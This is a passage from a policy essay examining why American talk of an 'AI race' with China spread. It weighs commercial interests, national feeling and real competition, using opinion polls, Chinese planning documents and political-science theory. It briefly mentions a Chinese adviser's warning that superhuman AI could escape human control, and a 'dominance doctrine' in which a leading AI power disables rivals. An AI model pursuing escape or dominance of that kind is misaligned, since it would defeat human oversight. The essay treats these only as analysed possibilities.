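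In Kennedy's case the doubt arose when the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth in April 1961. Kennedy announced the Moon landing as a goal six weeks later. His defence secretary and the head of NASA had advised him that such projects could be worth doing for prestige alone. In a meeting taped in November 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA, "I'm not that interested in space", and said that the hope of beating the Soviets justified the expense.

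Kennedy's remark is better evidence of motive than anything available on AI, because he made it privately to someone who would have welcomed a different answer. It shows that a president can enter a technology race mainly for national standing. Musgrave and Nexon also consider whether contractors' pursuit of public money could explain Apollo, but they prefer national standing as the explanation.

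Kennedy's concern was also calculated. He worried that allies and newly independent countries would judge the American system by its rockets. Concern for rank counts as nationalist sentiment, but here it looks more like a government pursuing an advantage than patriotic emotion. That concern depended on a particular crisis, and the reasons for Apollo weakened once Americans had won the race to the Moon and relations with Moscow had improved. If the AI race has the same source, it could end when Americans feel sure of their position again.

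Many Americans now doubt that their country leads in AI. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults in which 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI, 12 percent thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. A year earlier, a poll by Gallup and Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project found that 15 percent were confident that their country would have the most advanced AI in a decade, according to Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025). Musgrave and Nexon would expect a leading power to spend heavily amid this kind of doubt. The Trump administration's stated aim of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" is certainly about rank, but no private record like Kennedy's tape has come out to show whether rank motivated the people who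 wrote it.

### Images of Asia and ideas of mission

American hostility to China is much older than AI. Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article from autumn 2026, connects race talk to the "Yellow Peril", a racist image of Asians as a menace to the West, and to the anti-communist scares that followed the founding of the People's Republic in 1949. Leaders can draw on these images because their audiences already know them. The article calls hostility to China "a reliable source of rhetorical urgency". This is plausible, but the article quotes executives and politicians and offers no evidence of how listeners react. It also blames the executives for using the hostility, so it supports the explanation from interests at least as much as the one from national feeling.

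The nearest tests are again about trade. Mutz and Kim describe a 2013 experiment by Sabet in which Americans read about a company that stood to gain from easier trade. On average, respondents were no more protectionist when the company had a culturally unfamiliar name than when it had a British-sounding one, but racially prejudiced respondents were. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Importance of Race in Attitudes Toward Trade and Globalization* lists prejudice and ethnocentrism as known predictors of opposition to trade. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on AI. This may be because scholars of international relations were slow to study how race shapes opinion on foreign policy, as *Fairness according to Whom* notes.

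The space race is a problem for this mechanism, because Americans raced the Soviet Union without relying on images of Asia. Such images might make talk of a race harsher or easier to believe without being necessary for it.

The idea of a national mission gives Americans a reason to think that an American win would be good for everyone. Lehane's contrast between democratic and autocratic AI is one example. Karp offered another when he answered worries about surveillance by saying that "you will have far fewer rights if America's not in the lead". *Common Dreams* also quotes the businessman Kevin O'Leary, who was planning a very large data centre in Utah against strong local opposition. He told a CNN panel that anyone who wanted China to take over "our democracy, our free speech" should stop building data centres. Leach's study of Senate hearings is the closest thing to research on this language,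 but it covers witnesses and senators, not the public.

Polls make a sense of national mission look like a weaker explanation for the race framing. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* (2025), 53 percent of Americans said their country's unique characteristics made it the greatest in the world, while 69 percent of Chinese respondents said the same of China. If belief in national greatness were enough to produce race talk, such talk should be more common in China than in the United States, but Ó hÉigeartaigh thinks the opposite is true of talk about a race to superintelligence. People in China may feel less free to give a pollster an unpatriotic answer, so the gap may be smaller than it looks.

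### Do people take these views from leaders?

Many political scientists doubt that the public has much independent feeling about foreign policy. John Zaller argued in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) that most people know little about policy and build their opinions from the messages of politicians, journalists and experts, tending to accept those that suit their existing loyalties. When both parties' leaders agree, the public therefore tends to move with them, and when the leaders split, attentive supporters split too. Adam Berinsky applied a similar argument to American wars in *In Time of War* (2009) and found that public support followed agreement and disagreement among party leaders more closely than it followed casualties. The signals people take from leaders and parties, known as elite cues, ought to be powerful in AI policy because it is new, technical and unfamiliar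 to most voters. On this view, Americans worry about a race with China because leaders of both parties tell them there is one.

*A Bottom-Up Theory of Public Opinion about Foreign Policy* (Kertzer and Zeitzoff, 2017) opens with a case in which party leaders agreed but the public did not. During the 2014 war in Gaza, leaders of both parties in Washington firmly supported Israel. In a Pew poll, 60 percent of Republicans blamed Hamas for the violence, but Democrats were divided, with 29 percent blaming Hamas and 26 percent blaming Israel.

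Between 2014 and 2016, Kertzer and a colleague ran five experiments on about 4,500 American adults, described in the Weatherhead Center's *Elite Cues or Social Cues*. Participants read an invented news article about a policy debate, such as whether to send more American forces to Asia in response to a rising China. The articles varied in whether they reported Democrats or Republicans in favour. Some participants also learned that other people taking the survey supported or opposed the policy. Information about other ordinary Americans consistently moved opinion, while cues from politicians did so only in some cases. Trump voters and people with little trust in government paid the least attention to party leaders.

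Both effects were small compared with the effect of participants' general outlook, measured by how ready they were to use force and how large a role they wanted their country to play in the world. If the race framing works in the same way, a senator who talks about China mostly appeals to people who already agree with him. People also pick up the idea from one another, which a sponsor would struggle to control.

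The experiments do not settle the question for AI. Kertzer and Zeitzoff did not measure hostility to China, which is different from a readiness to use force. One invented article also cannot show the effect of ten years of speeches. People may have formed the outlook they brought to the experiment by listening to leaders when they were younger, and Zaller's theory also allows for existing loyalties. The two sides disagree mainly about how much of a person's outlook predates the latest speech.

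Pew's 2026 figures also leave room for doubt about whether the public takes its views from political leaders. Among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 54 percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats and people who lean Democratic. Leaders of both parties say that America must lead, so the gap should be smaller if people followed their own party's leaders. But Trump has made the race his own slogan, and some Democrats may be reacting against him, which is also a response to a leader.

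Leaders may also misjudge what the public feels. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, covering 4,852 foreign-policy professionals and 13,687 members of the public. The professionals consistently thought the public was more inward-looking than it was. Politicians might therefore speak of a race because they wrongly believe that voters demand it.

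### RAND's survey

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on AI. RAND surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's R1 appeared, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72 percent rated the importance of American world leadership in AI at 6 or more, and 37 percent gave it a 10. About 15 percent chose a number below 5. Asked how concerned they would be if China were the world leader, 72 percent answered 6 or more, and 38 percent chose 10.

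The ratings for American leadership and concern about China appear to measure related but separate attitudes. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, reports a correlation of 0.56 between them, so each accounts for only about a third of the variation in the other. RAND also compared people who said they knew AI applications well with people who did not, allowing for sex, education and age. Those who said they knew AI well gave American leadership a higher rating, but there was no real difference in concern about China.

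The survey supports the explanation from national feeling. If people feared a Chinese lead because of what AI can do, those who knew more about AI should have been noticeably more worried, or less worried if they thought it overrated. They were about as worried as everyone else, so the concern probably came from views people held before anyone mentioned AI. RAND also attributes it to broader views of competition with China. The later paper adds that the people most concerned about China were more likely to want the US government or private firms to run advanced AI, as one would expect if their concern came from distrust of a foreign country.

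A single survey cannot prove that national feeling came before the race framing. By the spring of 2025, Americans had been hearing about the race for eight years. RAND asked about familiarity with things like ChatGPT and self-driving cars, not how much political news people followed. Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have heard dozens of speeches about China, and would appear unfamiliar with AI but worried about China, as the theory of elite cues predicts. RAND's chart also shows concern rising slightly with familiarity.

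RAND did not ask what people thought of China in general, or how they would feel if Britain or Japan led the world in AI. Such questions would have shown whether people were worried about China or about coming second to anyone. An even better survey would measure feelings about China first and return to the same people after they had heard more about AI, as Mutz and Kim did for trade.

The worry also seems to have limited effect on what people do. RAND notes that DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in both Apple's and Google's American stores, and that a third of adults use TikTok. When Sargent and colleagues asked people whom they would trust to manage advanced AI, the most popular options were multinational and public-private partnerships, so a respondent could fear Chinese leadership and still want an international body in charge.

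### How American views of China have changed

Pew Research Center (2026) has asked Americans several times whether they see China as a partner, a competitor or an enemy. The figures are percentages of adults.

| Date | Partner | Competitor | Enemy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2012, by phone | 16 | 66 | 15 |
| Summer 2020, by phone | 16 | 57 | 26 |
| Spring 2021 | 9 | 55 | 34 |
| January 2022 | 9 | 54 | 35 |
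| Spring 2022 | 10 | 62 | 25 |
| Spring 2023 | 6 | 52 | 38 |
| Spring 2024 | 6 | 50 | 42 |
| Spring 2025 | 9 | 56 | 33 |
| January 2026 | 10 | 60 | 28 |

Pew moved from telephone interviews to its online panel between the second and third rows, so part of that jump may come from the change of method. General opinion followed a similar course. In 2005, 43 percent of Americans liked China and 35 percent disliked it, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans' views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (2026). The favourable share fell to 14 percent in 2023 and recovered to 27 percent in March 2026, when 71 percent still viewed China unfavourably, according to Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026).

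When Gallup asked Americans in 2020 to name their country's greatest enemy, Russia came first with 23 percent, so at most 23 percent named China. A year later 45 percent did. *Growing American Concern About The Middle Kingdom* (2021) attributes the rise partly to the pandemic and partly to months of campaign messages about China from Trump and Senate candidates. In 2024 China came first for the fourth year running, with 41 percent, according to the South China Morning Post's *About 40% of Americans see China as top US enemy in new poll*. Gallup has since reported that China and Russia still lead the list but that fewer people name either. In a 2026 poll, YouGov's *How Americans view US-China relations*, 35 percent wanted closer relations with China and 15 percent wanted more distant ones, down from 33 percent three years earlier.

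Changes in American opinion of China fit the spread of the race framing rather badly. Radio Free Asia's *Americans dislike China slightly less, survey finds* (2025) reports that unfavourable views fell from 81 to 77 percent in 2025, the first significant single-year fall since 2017. Americans were therefore warming to China in 2017, the year of Beijing's AI plan and Schmidt's warning, so some people were talking about a race before most of the public had turned against China. Hostility then grew while the framing spread. But from 2024 to early 2026 the share calling China an enemy fell by a third, while the framing spread further in Washington.

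A defender of the explanation from national feeling could answer that a race requires a competitor, not an enemy. The share who called China a competitor rose from 50 to 60 percent over the same two years. Most people who stopped calling China an enemy seem to have started calling it a competitor, and "race" may describe their view even better than before. This is a good answer, but two-thirds of Americans already called China a competitor in 2012, when hardly any of them had heard of an AI race. The feeling was therefore present long before the framing it is supposed to support.

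### An old feeling and a new framing

The obvious objection is that national feeling is too old to explain why the race framing became common only after 2017. Americans have preferred their compatriots, worried about their country's rank and distrusted Chinese power for generations, so something else must have changed in those years, whether in Beijing, in the companies or in the technology.

The reply is that China's plan, Schmidt's forecast and later DeepSeek account for the timing, while national feeling determined how people interpreted them. Americans could have seen the plan as boastful, or as a reason to propose joint research, but they saw it as a challenge. National feeling would also explain why the framing spread to people who gained nothing from it, and why the rival they name is the country Americans most often call an enemy.

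This reply can explain both why the framing was adopted and why it survives, but it can also explain too much. An old feeling that accounts for a race starting in 2017 could equally account for one starting in 2007, or for no race at all. The explanation is testable only if it predicts what happens to the framing when feelings change. Pew's figures suggest that some feelings change fast: the share calling China an enemy fell ten points between January and spring 2022, perhaps because Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and rose thirteen points in the following year. A framing that depended on seeing China as an enemy ought to rise and fall with that share, while one that depended on the steadier view of China as a competitor could last for decades.

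Age may matter more over the long run. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 56 percent of people aged 65 and over said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 26 percent of those under 30. YouGov also finds young adults much less likely to regard China as unfriendly or an enemy. If young adults keep these views as they age, the audience for the race framing will slowly shrink, but it won't if they become more concerned about national rank. A single survey cannot show which will happen.

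Canada and Britain also have strong AI researchers, but nobody speaks of an AI race against either. This may be because Americans like both countries. In February 2026, 80 percent of Americans held a favourable opinion of Canada and 76 percent of Britain, according to Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows*. Another possible explanation is that Americans name China because it is the only country close enough to catch up.

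## The case that the framing describes a real competition

If Americans name China because it is the only country close enough to overtake them, the race framing may have spread because it is roughly true. People who explain the framing by interests or national feeling can accept that the two countries compete, but they then have to show that the framing exaggerates the competition, or that Americans would have described the same facts differently without those influences.

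### A close rival that wants to lead

The Chinese government states its ambitions openly. In March 2026 the legislature passed the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy until 2030. The planners promise "extraordinary measures" to help China become a global leader in AI and other advanced technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). They also write of "fierce international competition" and warn that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats", in EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. An American official who owned no shares in an AI company and did not dislike China could read this and conclude that China was competing.

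Chinese models are also close behind American ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into one index of capability, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from late 2026, puts the current lag at about six and a half months, although the United States has roughly 16 times as much computing power for AI. The lag may be growing. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, November 2026) reports that it could reach nine months amid export controls and a crackdown on distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

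Other measures make the gap look smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent between the two countries' best models, taken from Stanford University's annual AI Index. This difference can be consistent with a lag of half a year, because on a test that the leading models have nearly mastered, a model half a year behind scores almost as well as the best. People can therefore cite a respectable source for saying either that China has caught up or that it is half a year behind.

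David Sacks, while he was the White House's AI adviser, said that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that "every month counts". A lead of that size is a reason to hurry only if being ahead at a particular moment has important consequences for the leader.

### Why cautious governments might race

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for a problem that could produce a race even if neither country wanted one. No government can be sure what a rival intends, so it arms itself to be safe. The rival, equally unsure, sees the new weapons as a threat and arms in turn. Both end up spending more and trusting each other less. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

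AI does badly on the second of these conditions, because an army and a hospital can use the same data centre. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that estimates of what a system can do are often wrong. Experts disagree about whether AI makes attacking easier. Some fear it could help a country find an enemy's submarines or design new biological weapons, while others expect countermeasures to work.

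The export controls show how the dilemma might operate. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, which its officials could defend as a precaution. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* points out that the 15th plan is China's first since then. The plan's drafters want an "independent, controllable" system of hardware and software. Any country that had lost its supply of foreign chips would want this for safety alone, but in Washington it can look like preparation for victory. The controls cannot have created China's wish to lead, because Beijing had already announced that goal in 2017.

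The security dilemma could spread race talk even if nobody profited from it or hated China. Kaufmann counted worst-case claims about many unrelated matters as a sign of threat inflation, but a government in a security dilemma has good reason to plan for the worst. The fairest way to apply his test is probably to ask whether the speaker admits that the worst case is only one possibility.

Race talk could also become true because people believe it. Rendall and colleagues think that China is not visibly racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but that it may feel compelled to if the American narrative takes hold. The evidence for this so far is thin, but one person's remark illustrates how it would happen. Transformer reports that a participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan had made life very hard for Chinese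 people who advocate safety guardrails.

### Three contests under one name

People who speak of an AI race may mean a race to AGI, a race to spread AI through the economy, or a military race. Each needs its own evidence, and only the race to AGI has anything like a finish line.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls the argument for that finish line the "dominance doctrine". In this doctrine, AI systems become good enough to do AI research, so the leader's progress speeds up and its lead grows. The leader then uses its better AI to develop weapons and defences that rivals cannot match, such as interceptors that stop nuclear missiles. Finally, it uses this advantage to shut down every other country's AI programme, by threat or by force. If this is right, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome, and Sacks's arithmetic makes sense. But a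 rival might steal or copy the leading model before the gap grew, and a nuclear power might find ways to keep its missiles usable.

Nobody wins the race to spread AI in this sense, since both countries can become richer by using it, as both did with electricity. Companies still compete for customers, and governments for influence over technical standards. In a military race one country's gain tends to be the other's loss, but a Lawfare article describes this race as "an ongoing accumulation of dangerous capabilities" with no fixed endpoint. The article rejects the race metaphor for that reason, and because knowledge about AI leaks easily.

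American officials do not all mean the same thing by the AI race. According to *Transformer*, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Sacks said that winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". Proving that China is not racing to AGI would therefore rebut Leopold Aschenbrenner and the Biden officials who thought like him, but it would barely weaken Sacks's argument.

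The Wire China, which calls the race to AGI a "powerful, yet misleading narrative", traces American claims about it to the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. By then the race framing was at least five years old. Sam Altman told a story about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" in 2017, but to intelligence officials, not the public. So even if the race to AGI is a fiction, it cannot explain why people first spoke of an AI race.

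### The dispute about AGI

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh makes the best-known case against the race to AGI in "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a chapter in a 2026 book. He argues against what he considers an American-made story of a race to superintelligence and lasting dominance.

His claim is narrower than its title suggests. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it "plausible" that a leader might at some point be able to keep its advantage indefinitely. But he denies that China is now racing for that advantage. Aschenbrenner's position was closer to his than one might expect. In 2024 Aschenbrenner wrote of what would follow "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for AGI, which treats Chinese participation as still to come.

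Much of the evidence about the Chinese state supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. In August 2025 China's State Council set out the country's main programme for AI in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). Its targets concern use, with AI agents and smart devices due to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. The document covers factories, farms, schools, clinics and government offices in detail. *Transformer* notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence.

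The Five-Year Plan mentions something like AGI, and people have argued about the phrase ever since. In EUCLERA's translation, the plan encourages work on several technologies, including AI agents and AI for robots, "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". The state news agency's English version, Xinhua's *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026), uses the full term "artificial general intelligence". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI.

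Other readers think this gives the phrase too much weight. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a tool with many uses more than a mind that matches a person's. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) calls the wording "deliberately cautious", because "exploring pathways" commits Beijing to no date or method. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that AGI got less than half a sentence in 140 pages. In the comments, one reader pointed out that the same phrase had been in Chinese AI plans since 2017. The reply was that officials' promotions usually depend on the priorities in a five-year plan, so the move was still a step up. That is a reasonable view, but the step is very small compared with a crash programme.

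*Transformer* also argues that a state-led race to AGI would need centralised computing power, and that Beijing has made no concerted move in that direction. The second claim goes a little too far. The State Council wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology", and the Five-Year Plan includes feasibility studies for building such clusters, along with national monitoring and scheduling of computing power. The planners say they want to match supply with demand and cut costs for smaller firms. But the same machines could train a very large model, so an American analyst's worry about them would have some basis.

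The evidence for a race to AGI is stronger for Chinese companies than for the Chinese state. The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies aiming at superintelligence, and cite a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective. *Transformer* counters that the sums involved are small, since Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But this comparison leaves out Alibaba, which can spend far more than a start-up like Zhipu.

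Chinese talk of superintelligence also seems to have increased. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing, but they cite as counterevidence an NBC News headline from October 2025 that China was "starting to talk about AI superintelligence". Some of this talk is about danger. At the annual legislative meetings of March 2026, Qi Xiangdong, who chairs a cybersecurity company and sits on a national advisory body, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities could escape human control. Several prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, thinks AGI will need a body and experience of the physical world.

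China's openness is perhaps the strongest evidence against a state race. Most leading Chinese companies let anyone download their best models, and the State Council wants more of this. A government that expected the first AGI to settle the world order would be unlikely to encourage companies to give their work away. Rendall and colleagues see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that the American government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

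Public evidence could miss a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI, since the original was secret. But such a project would need a large share of the country's scarce advanced chips, which would be hard to hide from the companies that went without them. As of late 2026, some Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, and the state has not visibly organised itself to reach it first.

### Competition over customers and weapons

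The competition to spread AI is much easier to document. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a comparison by Bloomberg Businessweek, describes a test in which seven models each built a website for an imaginary coffee shop. Most of the sites worked perfectly. The job cost $48.99 with Anthropic's Fable 5, $11.91 with Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and $4.08 with Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a Chinese model. One website is a very small test, and OpenAI's cheap model cost about the same as Alibaba's. But it is fair to call this competition, because American companies are losing customers to Chinese ones.

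Both governments also want the world to use their country's technology. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* describes Beijing as treating AI as a general-purpose technology and a source of geopolitical leverage, which is close to what Sacks wanted for the United States. The word "race", used only in this sense, exaggerates a little because there is no finish, but it describes real policies on both sides.

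Military AI is the area where worried officials have the most reason to speak of a race, but also where a race is hardest to prove. Each side has an obvious motive to want better military AI and an equally obvious motive to conceal how good its own is. The State Council asks officials to improve their ability to use AI "in maintaining and shaping national security", and the Five-Year Plan has separate chapters on modernising the armed forces. The Pentagon has greatly increased its AI budget. Rendall and colleagues expect competition of this kind to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis.

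### How people in China talk about it

The Chicago Council's poll found more belief in national greatness in China than in the United States, but talk of a race to AGI seems to be rarer there. In the state press, China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The State Council wants to treat AI as "an international public good". Graham Webster, a Stanford scholar of Chinese technology policy, told *Transformer* that Americans have a "heroic narrative" in which one lab reaches the frontier and humanity enters a new era, and that he did not see this "in most of Chinese discourse".

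Chinese officials and journalists talk about rank and rivalry. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported in October that the gap had shrunk to around 3 percent, "the lowest on record". Premier Li Qiang boasted in March that Chinese models led the world's open-source AI. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted by MIT FutureTech, recalls that five years earlier Chinese policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling "too far behind the US". But official enthusiasm has limits. Caixin Global's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) finds the five-year plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" for a country whose developers had made seven of the 28 strongest language models. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, had expected "a lot of hype", though she wrote before the legislature adopted the plan.

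National feeling seems able to make people keep score against a rival, but not to make them believe that AGI is near and that whoever builds it first will dominate. Americans mostly heard that from companies and researchers. National feeling still mattered in the United States, because once people held that belief, distrust of China gave them a reason to fear that China would build AGI first.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Chinese government influences what newspapers print and what executives say in public. Officials may also avoid talking about a race because doing so would invite tighter export controls. Evidence about ordinary conversation is especially poor. Webster's judgement is an expert's impression, and nobody seems to have counted how often Chinese sources talk about a race, as CSET did for American ones.

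The explanation from interests has a problem here too. Chinese AI companies need money, and could presumably ask Beijing for it by warning that America will win the race to AGI. Perhaps they don't because Beijing mainly rewards useful applications, so a company that wants support talks about factories and hospitals. That fits the idea that speakers choose arguments to suit whoever pays, but it is an after-the-fact explanation of the kind Woolgar warned about.

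### Why truth does not settle the cause

Showing that a framing is true does not show why people adopted it. China was close behind in March 2025, when OpenAI used that fact to argue for its own policy proposals, but OpenAI could have chosen a true argument because it was useful. People can also sincerely believe a false framing. Eric Schmidt's 2017 forecast that China would overtake the United States was wrong by Epoch's index, but that does not show he was insincere.

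A more useful question is whether the talk changes when the facts do. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind, yet people in Washington still describe China as catching up. Several told Qian that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but none had a clear answer when asked how big. Qian, who researches Chinese AI at GovAI, an AI governance research centre, concludes that the worry about China is "less of a capability problem than a psychological one", and that people mistake China's ambitions for achievements.

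Someone who believes in the dominance doctrine can reply that wanting the largest possible lead is rational if a few months might decide everything. The reply works for that person, but not for officials who think AGI is a distraction and still speak of a race America must win.

If the facts sustain the framing, it should last as long as China stays close and weaken if China falls well behind. If a third country overtook China, that country should become the named rival. The security dilemma predicts a more persistent framing, because a government that cannot see its rival's plans may keep preparing after the rival has fallen behind. Ahmed reports that China's lag may grow to nine months. If it does, researchers could test these predictions by checking whether people in Washington express less concern.

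## How the explanations combine, and what each predicts about durability

Interests, national feeling and real competition could all contribute. A company might talk about a race because voters already distrust China, its executives might come to believe what they say, and Congress might then write the idea into laws that outlast both the company's need and the voters' distrust. A combined account like this is probably closer to the truth than any single explanation, but it is harder to test because it can fit almost any evidence unless its steps are spelled out.

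### Why sponsors pick a frame that fits

The first step is the sponsor's choice of words. *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow, 2000) reviews research on how activists describe their causes. Activists develop some frames deliberately, to recruit members or raise money, and they try to connect what they want with what people already think. One technique, called frame bridging, links an organisation to opinions that nobody has yet organised. An executive who says that a safety bill would help China does the same with opinions about China.

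Benford and Snow use "resonance" to explain why some frames move people and others don't. Resonance depends on a frame's credibility and its salience, meaning how much it matters to its audience. A frame is more credible if its sponsors act consistently with it, if people can point to events that seem to confirm it, and if the speakers have standing. It is more salient if it touches beliefs that are central to people's lives, matches their everyday experience, and fits their culture's stories.

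The race framing does well on some of these counts. DeepSeek's R1 gave people an event to point to. Even weak evidence can serve if the intended audience believes it. Benford and Snow's extreme example is the Heaven's Gate cult, whose members killed themselves because they believed that a spacecraft was following a comet. In the mixed account, real competition therefore supplies events, but those events do not determine what people conclude from them. Credible speakers have also been easy to find. Peace groups in the 1980s had a retired admiral and other former defence insiders speak for them, and the twelve former defence officials who objected to the House antitrust bills lent technology companies the same kind of authority.

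The framing does worse on consistency and everyday experience. Washington has allowed chip sales to China, which is an obvious inconsistency, although Benford and Snow found little research on how much such contradictions weaken a frame. Hardly any Americans encounter the race in daily life. They encounter AI at work or on their phones, sometimes through Chinese apps that they like. A frame with a familiar story but little connection to experience might win agreement in a poll without changing what people do, which is roughly what RAND found.

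Explaining a frame's success by its resonance is risky, because anyone who knows that the frame succeeded can find a belief that it fits. Benford and Snow state most of their propositions as hypotheses, and they single out one of the few studies of a frame that failed. In that case, feminist arguments won little support in the Czech Republic after communism, partly because the old regime had imposed paid work on women who still did most of the housework. Researchers need to study more failed frames and to measure how well a frame fits people's beliefs before it succeeds or fails.

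Their review also contains a case in which resonance was not the deciding factor. Valocchi found that the American civil rights movement settled on a language of rights and integration because of who controlled the funding, which organisation could win over political elites, and which organisations those elites repressed. The race framing might likewise have beaten talk of cooperation because its sponsors had more money and better access to Washington, even if both would have appealed equally to the public.

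Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, apply the idea to AI and write that a frame's reach and longevity depend on its resonance. But they define resonance as agreement with the *interests* of a person or group, and count cultural heritage and everyday experience as examples. By that definition, race talk resonates both with an investor who likes it for his portfolio and with a veteran who likes it out of patriotism, so the word can't help separate the two explanations. Anthis and colleagues did not study the race framing. Their software analysed 371,312 newspaper articles and found a topic that they labelled "China Rising", with "geopolitical" and "tightening" among its nearest words. They treat such topics as building blocks from which people assemble frames, and did not measure any frame's effect.

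### How a useful claim becomes a belief

The second step concerns the speakers. In *Myths of Empire*, Jack Snyder argues that great powers have so often harmed themselves by expanding too far partly because of coalitions. Groups that each wanted something, such as colonies, warships or protection from imports, supported one another's projects and justified the whole package as necessary for national survival. Often both they and the public came to believe this. Once that happened, leaders had trouble learning from failure, and in several cases the policy helped drive its supporters from power.

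One of Snyder's examples is the British reaction to a handful of French explorers heading for Fashoda, an outpost on the Upper Nile. British leaders feared that France would dam the river and ruin Egypt, the Egyptians would revolt, Britain would lose the Suez Canal and then India, and the British economy would collapse. Snyder thinks that no step in this chain survives scrutiny, but Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda in 1898. The dominance doctrine is also a chain of steps, from a lead of a few months to lasting control of the world. Its steps may be better supported than those of 1898, but anyone who relies on the doctrine should have to defend each one separately.

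Snyder's coalitions fit AI only in part. Defence contractors, developers who want fewer rules and members of Congress who want new power plants can all use the race to justify their requests without opposing one another. The coalition breaks down over export controls, because Nvidia loses sales from a policy that others justify by the same race. The framing therefore seems to be an argument that competing groups all find useful, more than the slogan of one alliance, and if one group stops using it, the others can continue.

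Speakers can persuade themselves of their own claims, a process the political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls "blowback". In *Militarism* (2001), he argues that armed forces exaggerate foreign dangers to gain money, size and prestige, and usually do not want a war. But after repeating the exaggerations to civilians for long enough, officers may believe them and start to call for war. He adds a slower version, in which a younger generation grows up on the exaggerations and acts on them after taking power. In AI, an executive who began to mention China on a lobbyist's advice might come to believe the warnings. The slower version might affect a congressional aide who started work in 2018 and has only known offices where people described AI as a race with China.

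It is very hard to show that blowback has happened, as Van Evera's own argument illustrates. He claims that armed forces have no built-in preference for war. The obvious counterexamples are Germany before 1914 and Japan before 1941, where officers pressed civilians to fight. He sets these cases aside because the officers had also worked unusually hard to shape civilian opinion and "may well have" absorbed their own message. But officers who wanted war from the start would have worked just as hard. Only private records could show which reading is right. The second-best test is whether an executive keeps warning of a race after the warning starts to hurt his company. If he does, he has probably come to believe it, or believed it all along.

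### Laws, offices and careers

The last step is institutional lock-in, in which a framing persists because people have built laws, budgets, offices and careers on it. Friedman explains how this happens in his Cato Institute chapter. A successful agency trains its staff for particular tasks, and the people who do the most important tasks rise to run it. A new mission would need different specialists and push the present leaders aside, so those leaders accept only changes that suit the existing work. NATO's supporters, for example, have offered various justifications for the alliance since the Soviet Union collapsed.

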